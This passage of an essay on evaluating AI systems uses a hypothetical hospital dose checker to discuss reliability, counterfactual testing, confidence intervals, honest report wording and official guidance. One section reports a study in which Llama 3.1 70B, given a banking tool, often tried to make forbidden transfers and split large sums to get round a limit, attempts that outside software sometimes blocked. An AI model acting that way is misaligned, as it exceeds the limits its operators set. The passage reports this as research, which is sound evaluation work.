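Interventions don't always produce such clear results. In many of the bracket networks, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found patterns of attention (the weight a network gives to each earlier symbol) that reflected nesting. Networks with these patterns usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers flattened the most common type of pattern, networks that had it followed the rule *more* often. The pattern was interfering with following the rule, even though it was a good predictor of it. The networks were also tiny, and the possible rules were known. The researchers expect the method to be harder to apply to large networks.

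Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose in *Beyond Accuracy* that evaluators score internal mechanisms alongside accuracy. They trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries, one with the database's column names shown during training and one that had to guess them. The model without the names still got 93.5% of table and column names right on new requests, compared with 99.1% for the other. The researchers then checked whether changing a name in the database description affected each model's preferred answer, and whether the effect ran through the same part of the network each time. The properly trained model passed on 76 of 100 examples and the other on 59, so a pass on one example favours the properly trained model by a factor of only about 1.3.

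Their ordinary accuracy figures provide a much sharper test. When they withheld the database description, the properly trained model's share of exactly correct queries fell from 94.0% to zero, while the guesser still got 72.1% right. At present, changing the input is often the better way to find out what a system depends on, and it doesn't require access to the system's internals, which a vendor may refuse.

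### The model and the system around it

An evaluator also has to decide whose successes to count. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, control of a simulated bank account. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums to get round the limit. Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write text, but it often tried to break them when it had a tool for making transfers.

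In some runs, software outside the model blocked every forbidden transfer. Llama attempted a violation in 82% of these runs when the prompt required some arithmetic first. Anyone who checked only the accounts afterwards would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the model had followed the rules.

In other runs the software blocked nothing, and Llama completed a violation in 41% of them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley interpret the gap between 82% and 41% as the share of violations that the safeguards stopped, but that can't be right, because the 41% comes from runs without blocking. They don't explain why Llama broke the rules less often in those runs. The study still establishes that a model's record and its system's record can differ enormously, although both models are old by the standards of 2026.

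Suppose the dose checker misses 4% of excessive doses, and nurses notice four out of five of these before giving the drug. The hospital as a whole then misses 0.8%, within its limit of 1%, while the checker alone misses four times the limit. The hospital can claim that its process for giving medicines meets the specification, but the vendor can't claim this for the checker. At a hospital with busier nurses, the nurses might notice fewer of the doses the checker misses.

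Results for a bare model can be equally misleading about a system built on it. Many safety tests describe a situation to an LLM and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same LLM would behave. The agent would receive a stream of emails and files instead of a short description, and would act through tools instead of picking from a list of answers. They call their evidence preliminary. Yu, Carroll and Bentley's results support their argument, since Llama's written refusals did not predict the transfers it attempted.

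### Whether reliability is enough

A hospital might say it doesn't care how the checker works as long as it is right. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a view of this kind about computer simulations whose calculations are too long and complex for anyone to follow. Their view is a version of *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On their version, *computational reliabilism*, a scientist can justifiably believe a simulation's result because the simulation is reliable, even if the scientist can't trace how it reached that result.

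This view fits much of ordinary practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The view also seems to justify trusting B while the faulty defaults remain, since a nurse who believed B's outputs would nearly always be right. But whether a process is reliable depends on how we describe it. B is reliable on prescriptions from the unrepaired software but may not be on prescriptions in general, so reliabilists face a version of the reference class problem.

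Durán and Formanek also ask for more than a pass rate. Their evidence of reliability includes checking and validating the program, testing whether its results are robust, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. The hospital's edits would belong on that list.

Other philosophers think that statistics alone leave something out, however high the probability. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a driver who crashes at night while avoiding a taxi. The driver didn't see its colour, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The taxi was therefore 60% likely to be Red Cab's, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay on that basis. A witness's report of a red taxi would be a different kind of evidence, because the taxi's colour would have helped to cause the report. The size of Red Cab's fleet has no such connection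 with the accident.

Martin Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), describes the gap in terms of explanation. In his example, a computer chooses its background colour at random, with 999,999 chances in a million of blue. Someone in the next room who knows this and believes the screen is blue is very likely to be right. Someone who looks at the screen and sees blue may be slightly less likely to be right, since poor eyesight or lighting can cause mistakes. But if the screen is in fact red, the second person's mistake needs an explanation, while the first person's doesn't, because an unlikely outcome was always possible. Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if an error would need explaining in this way.

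The difference could matter to a doctor. Suppose a manager wants to reprimand a doctor over one flagged prescription, and 95% of the checker's flags are right whether the hospital uses A or B. A's flag resembles the witness's report. The dose in this prescription produced it, and if the flag is wrong, something must explain the error, such as a misread "every other day". B's flag is more like the evidence from the size of the fleet. B raises it because the doctor prescribed a drug whose doses are usually excessive, and would have raised it even if she had carefully corrected the default. (The comparison isn't exact, because choosing that drug helps cause an excessive dose through the default.) With B, the manager would not be justified in reprimanding the doctor before looking at the prescription.

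A reliabilist can reply that knowing why a checker succeeds doesn't make a given flag any more likely to be right. This is a strong reply when the hospital is deciding whether to install a checker, because it is choosing a policy for 100,000 prescriptions a year and should weigh the number and severity of the errors. But the reply doesn't support the claim that the checker meets its function, since B is as reliable as A on this ward and ignores the doses it is supposed to check. An explanation also has a practical use that a pass rate lacks. If the hospital knows it has B, it can predict that repairing the ordering software will make the checker much worse, before any patient is affected.

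### The objection that the edits yield only frequencies

The hospital believes it has A because 196 of 200 answers changed. That is also a frequency, so accepting it may seem arbitrary if 990 passes out of 1,000 weren't enough.

The hospital uses the two counts for different inferences, though. It uses the 990 passes to estimate how often the checker will be right on similar prescriptions. It uses the 196 changes to judge whether the checker's answers depend on the amounts or the names, not to estimate how often the checker will be right on edited prescriptions. Nearly 200 answers should change if they depend on the amounts, and almost none if they depend on the names. About 990 passes would be expected in either case.

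The hospital also made the differences within each pair itself. In its records, certain names and excessive doses nearly always appear together. In the edited pairs, only the number of tablets differs, so a change in the checker's answer must come from either that number or run-to-run variation, which the hospital can measure by running the originals twice. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when they give a drug to a random half of their patients. They observe only two recovery rates, but a large enough difference between them is good evidence that the drug works.

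The objection is still right that counting leaves some possibilities open. The edits can't exclude a rival that nobody has thought of. Nearly all the 200 overdoses also came from the few drugs with faulty defaults, so they are weak evidence about how the checker treats other drugs. The hospital can fill that gap by taking correct prescriptions for the other drugs and *raising* the number of tablets until each is over the limit. System A should start flagging them and B should not. A pharmacist needs to work out these doses only once, so the hospital can rerun the same pairs whenever the vendor updates the model.

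## Writing the evaluation report

Testing a checker on edited prescriptions can reveal whether its answers depend on the dose, but many evaluators never run this test. They have only a count of passes, which they must describe to people who didn't see the test. Suppose the hospital has only a pass count from one test on 1,000 prescriptions, and its managers will use the report to decide whether to install the checker.

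### What the report has to state

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI systems that do scientific research, recommends that evaluators report the task and intended claim, the version of the data, the scoring, the sample and the unit they averaged over, and the conditions in which the result applies. An evaluator who has only frequencies should spell out a few more things:

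1. The specification, and whether it is universal or statistical. If there is a required rate, the report should give the date on which someone set it. Kaur recommends publishing the decision criteria and the sampling plan before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to the result.

2. What counted as a trial. If the hospital passed a prescription whenever any of three attempts was right, a checker that fails at random 1% of the time would appear to fail once in a million. Refusals and error messages need a rule too. Encarnación and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures and reported them separately. By that method, a checker that returned an error on 200 prescriptions and was right on 792 of the other 800 would score 99%, so the separate figure is essential.

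3. The exact numbers of passes and trials. A score of 99% could mean 99 out of 100, with a confidence interval from 94.6% to almost 100%, or 9,900 out of 10,000, with an interval from 98.8% to 99.2%.

4. How the cases were drawn, and whether the developers learned anything from them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the vendor rewrote the checker's instructions after seeing its failures, the same 1,000 prescriptions are no longer a fair test.

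5. The number of runs per case. NIST gives an example in which a group of LLMs averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging logical arguments. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent from run to run than their answers to any one logic question. The hospital ran each prescription once, so it should say that it can't tell constant failures from intermittent ones.

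6. Who or what scored the outputs, and how often the scorer was wrong. For automated scoring, the International Network wants a comparison with human judgements on a representative sample.

7. The interval, how it allows for similar cases, and which cases it is about. If the checker always gives the same answer to the same prescription, its accuracy on these 1,000 is exactly 99.0% and needs no interval. The interval is about other prescriptions drawn in the same way. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population of similar ones.

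8. Results for each subgroup and each kind of error.

9. The version of the system and the dates of the test. Encarnación and colleagues reached their model through an API name ending in "latest", which could refer to a different model a few months later. They collected all their responses within a week to limit the effect of such changes.

10. The conditions, including the interface, settings, tools and data feed, and whether a person checks the output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that acts alone.

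11. That the test did not examine how the outputs come about, if it didn't. Otherwise most readers will assume that a dose checker with a high score is checking doses.

The hospital should also publish the failures themselves where it can. A reader who sees all ten might notice that several contain "every other day". When the Princeton researchers read transcripts of AI agents doing simulated customer service, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, a pattern the final scores didn't show.

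### Which sentences the evidence permits

Kaur offers a "claims ladder" for tests that find no failures, which lists how many trials each claim needs. If someone runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench without a harmful output and the failure rate in question is 1%, they can claim that the result shifts the odds tenfold towards safety. If the rate in question is one in 10,000, they can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 174. Kaur thinks they should write that instead of "no harmful outputs were observed".

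Every claim on her ladder is about a failure rate. Claims about use and function need other kinds of evidence, as the following sentences about the dose checker illustrate:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs | Can the hospital write it? |
|---|---|---|
| "It passed 990 of these 1,000 cases." | A record of the outputs and a scorer who applied the specification correctly | Yes |
| "The 95% confidence interval for prescriptions drawn in the same way is 98.0% to 99.5%." | Random draws that had no influence on the system, with an allowance for similar cases | Yes |
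| "It meets the 98% requirement for such prescriptions." | A requirement set before the test, and an interval entirely above it | Yes, but it couldn't write this about 99% |
| "It will meet the 98% requirement on our wards next year." | The same version, patients and ordering software as in the test, or regular checks on live prescriptions | Only if it expects none of these to change |
| "Its answers depend on the dose and the patient's limit." | Discriminating tests, such as edited prescriptions | No |
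| "It meets its specified function." | An agreed statement of the function, support for every item in the specification, and the evidence for the two sentences above | No |

The ten failures have already refuted an even stronger sentence, "It is right on every prescription".

The fifth sentence doesn't depend on the fourth. A hospital that tested the checker on edited prescriptions but not on a random sample could say what the checker's answers depend on without knowing how often they are right.

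If the hospital needs only a stated pass rate on stated prescriptions, it could write "It meets its statistical specification for prescriptions from the present ordering software". That claim requires no evidence about how the checker works, so the hospital could also make it about System B, which goes by drug names. But a reader who sees "meets its specified function" will expect the checker to respond to an excessive dose of any drug, and frequencies from this hospital can't support that expectation.

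Small changes in wording can also make a claim stronger. Yu and colleagues recommend "observed frequency", "empirical rate" or "sample proportion" for benchmark results, because "probability" can lead people to generalise. "Reliably" carries a similar risk. The Princeton researchers warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability, because results vary from run to run.

### The dose checker's report, written twice

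The contract requires the checker to be right on 98% of prescriptions, and the hospital has also set separate limits on missed overdoses and false alarms. A report in the usual style might read:

> We evaluated our AI dose checker on 1,000 real prescriptions. It was 99% accurate, which shows that it reliably detects excessive doses and is ready for use throughout the hospital.

A corrected version would be longer:

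> The hospital tested version 2.3 of the dose checker, with the ward's own settings and data feed, on 1,000 prescriptions. Staff drew these at random from all those doctors entered between January and June 2026. An output is right if it flags a daily dose above the patient's limit or leaves any other prescription unflagged. The checker read each prescription once. Two pharmacists scored every output separately, and a third settled the four cases where they disagreed. The hospital set all the requirements before the test.

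| Requirement | Result | 95% interval | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on at least 98% of prescriptions | 990 of 1,000 | 98.04% to 99.49% | Yes |
| Misses at most 1% of excessive doses | Missed 0 of 50 | 0% to 7.1% | Not settled |
| Flags at most 2% of other prescriptions | Flagged 10 of 950 | 0.5% to 2.05% | Not settled |
| Misses at most 1% of children's excessive doses | Missed 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% | Not settled |
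| Flags at most 2% of children's other prescriptions | Flagged 8 of 95 | 3.7% to 15.9% | No, the rate is too high |
| Never misses a dose of more than ten times the limit | Missed 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% | Not settled |

> All these prescriptions came from ordering software whose default dose is too high for some drugs. The hospital did not test whether the checker works out the dose or relies on something that usually accompanies an excessive dose, such as the drug's name.

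The revised wording replaces "our AI dose checker" with a specific version and its settings, because the vendor may replace the model and the result wouldn't automatically apply to the new one. "Real-world" roughly indicated where the prescriptions came from but not who chose them. A vendor who picked 1,000 easy prescriptions from real records could use the same term.

The 99% pass rate still appears in the first row of the table, but five of the six requirements are either unmet or unsettled. The claim that the checker "reliably detects excessive doses" loses the most support, because only 50 of the prescriptions contained an excessive dose. The other 940 passes were prescriptions that the checker correctly did not flag, and a checker that never flagged anything would have passed those too.

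The interval in the first row accounts for prescriptions from the same doctor tending to be alike. With 40 doctors, about 25 prescriptions each and a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 prescriptions provide as much information as about 806 independent ones. The lower limit is barely above 98%, and one more failure would have left that requirement unsettled too. The interval in the third row is adjusted in the same way, and the rest are ordinary exact intervals.

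Two pharmacists scored every output, also because the margin was so thin. If the second pharmacist had rechecked only 100 of the 990 passes and found no mistakes, up to about 29 of the 990 could still have been wrong by the rule of three, and the true score on the test could have been as low as 96%.

The revised report omits "ready for use throughout the hospital" because that is a decision, which depends on the consequences of the errors. The results for children are evidence against it anyway. The new last paragraph gives the managers a reason to ask for another test before anyone repairs the ordering software.

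### What evaluators publish now

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in a survey published in January 2026. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only metric was the proportion of outputs that passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Just 72 stated which risks or problems they left out.

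A proportion is the right statistic for a frequency claim, so the 79% is not an error rate. The lack of intervals and statements of coverage is more serious, although anyone who has the counts and knows how the cases were drawn can add an interval later. The survey covers only safety benchmarks, so the share may differ for tests of ability.

Kaur reviewed nine documents in which AI developers disclose safety results. Only one result came with exact numbers of harmful cases and trials, and none came with the information about similar cases that a reader needs to interpret it. The one result with exact numbers must be the Claude 2 figure of four prompts out of 328, since that model card is among the nine, though it counts prompts rather than responses. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and Claude 2 dates from 2023, so newer documents may report results more fully.

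She proposes a template with 22 fields for developers to fill in for each category of harm. Many of the fields overlap with the list above, including the trial unit, exact counts, responses per prompt, correlation between similar prompts, and two confidence bounds, one of them adjusted for that correlation. Other fields are specific to attempts to provoke harmful outputs, such as how often the developer's method succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability and how often against an acceptable one. The template also has a field for the strongest claim that the test supports.

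Fuller reporting is possible. In their audit of GPT-5.3 Instant, Encarnación and colleagues give the number of questions from each benchmark, the number of runs, the access method, the search setting and the temperature. They chose the number of questions by calculating that they needed at least 197 to detect a small difference in accuracy. Readers still have to be careful with the overall scores, because the sample included 18 questions from each of BBQ's 11 categories. The BBQ score therefore weights every category equally, which is unlikely to match anyone's actual use.

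A recent benchmark from the company Scale AI illustrates how little an evaluator can conclude from a headline score. DualChem, which Scale developed with a US government centre, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 models were generally 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. If each question ran once and the questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the best score would be about 63% to 71%. But experts curated the questions rather than drawing them at random from a larger set, so it is unclear which other questions the interval would apply to. An evaluator can safely write that the best models answered about two-thirds of these 600 questions correctly.

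### What official texts ask for

The government centre behind DualChem, part of NIST, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In January 2026 it published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide's practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

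The Princeton researchers' comment discusses the draft's reporting practices. The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The researchers support all this but want more on reliability, including several runs per task and a record of the worst failures. In their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call their findings preliminary and say they used a limited set of benchmarks.

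NIST has since published drafts on other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was open for comments until 6 October. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announces a draft on measuring how much AI helps the people who use it.

The International Network's guidance complements the NIST draft by telling evaluators to define what they are measuring before the test, list what they have excluded and include the objective in the report. But interpreting results is outside its scope, so an evaluator who follows all of it still has to work out which claims the score supports.

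*Statement 26* of Australia's official guidance requires government agencies to define how they decide whether a test has passed, and notes that one run may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary. *Statement 27* requires them to test a system's performance "to verify the correctness" of the system against metrics defined beforehand. That wording makes it very easy to conclude that a system meets its specified function because it passes often enough. If the checker meets a 98% metric, it is right often enough by that metric, but it may still give 20 wrong answers in every 1,000.

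Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to disclose any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. A vendor who knew about the faulty defaults or the results for children may therefore have to disclose them. Neither article requires the instructions to include the number of trials or a confidence interval, so "99% of prescriptions classified correctly" could satisfy much of the wording.

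These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. General-purpose models have separate rules. As the International Network notes, the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to be internally valid, reproducible and informative about real-world conditions.

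### Cost, and readers who skip the caveats

Evaluators may object that all this is too expensive. Kaur replies that her template only needs data that a laboratory already has when it runs a test. That is true of the counts, the version and the number of runs, but the template also covers how a model responds to reworded prompts and unfamiliar kinds of attack, which a developer would need new tests to find out. Kaur acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often an attack succeeds against an acceptable model.

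Most of the hospital's corrected report comes straight from its records. The main extra cost is paying a second pharmacist for about 33 hours to score 1,000 prescriptions at two minutes each. A small clinic might reasonably decide not to pay for that. It could still write "one pharmacist scored the outputs, and nobody checked the scoring" at no cost, so that readers know the failure rate is uncertain. The objection therefore justifies measuring less, but is a poor reason to leave out what the evaluators did or didn't measure. The International Network advises evaluators to balance the number of cases and runs against their budget, and considers it an open question whether cheaper evaluations count as good practice.

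If evaluators publish their test questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Scale withholds DualChem's data for this reason, and the hospital also has to protect patients' privacy. Evaluators who withhold their test cases can still publish the counts, the sampling method and a description of the failures, and let an independent auditor see the cases.

The objection that people don't read caveats is harder to answer. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urges NIST to consider non-technical readers, because evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. A manager who sees "99% accurate" on the first page may never reach the table of results for children, and a longer report could make that more likely.

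The hospital can reduce the problem by putting the most important limits next to the score. Eight false alarms in 95 children's prescriptions are a result, and they belong on the first page as much as the 990 passes do. A short form needs three sentences, with the count and its source in the first, the requirements in the second, and what the test left unexamined in the third. For the dose checker, it could read:

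> Version 2.3 of the dose checker was right on 990 of 1,000 prescriptions drawn at random from this hospital's records for January to June 2026. This meets the 98% requirement overall, but the checker raised too many false alarms for children, and the test included too few overdoses to show that the checker misses at most 1% of them. The hospital did not test whether the checker works out the dose or relies on other clues, so the result may not hold if the ordering software, the patients or the checker changes.
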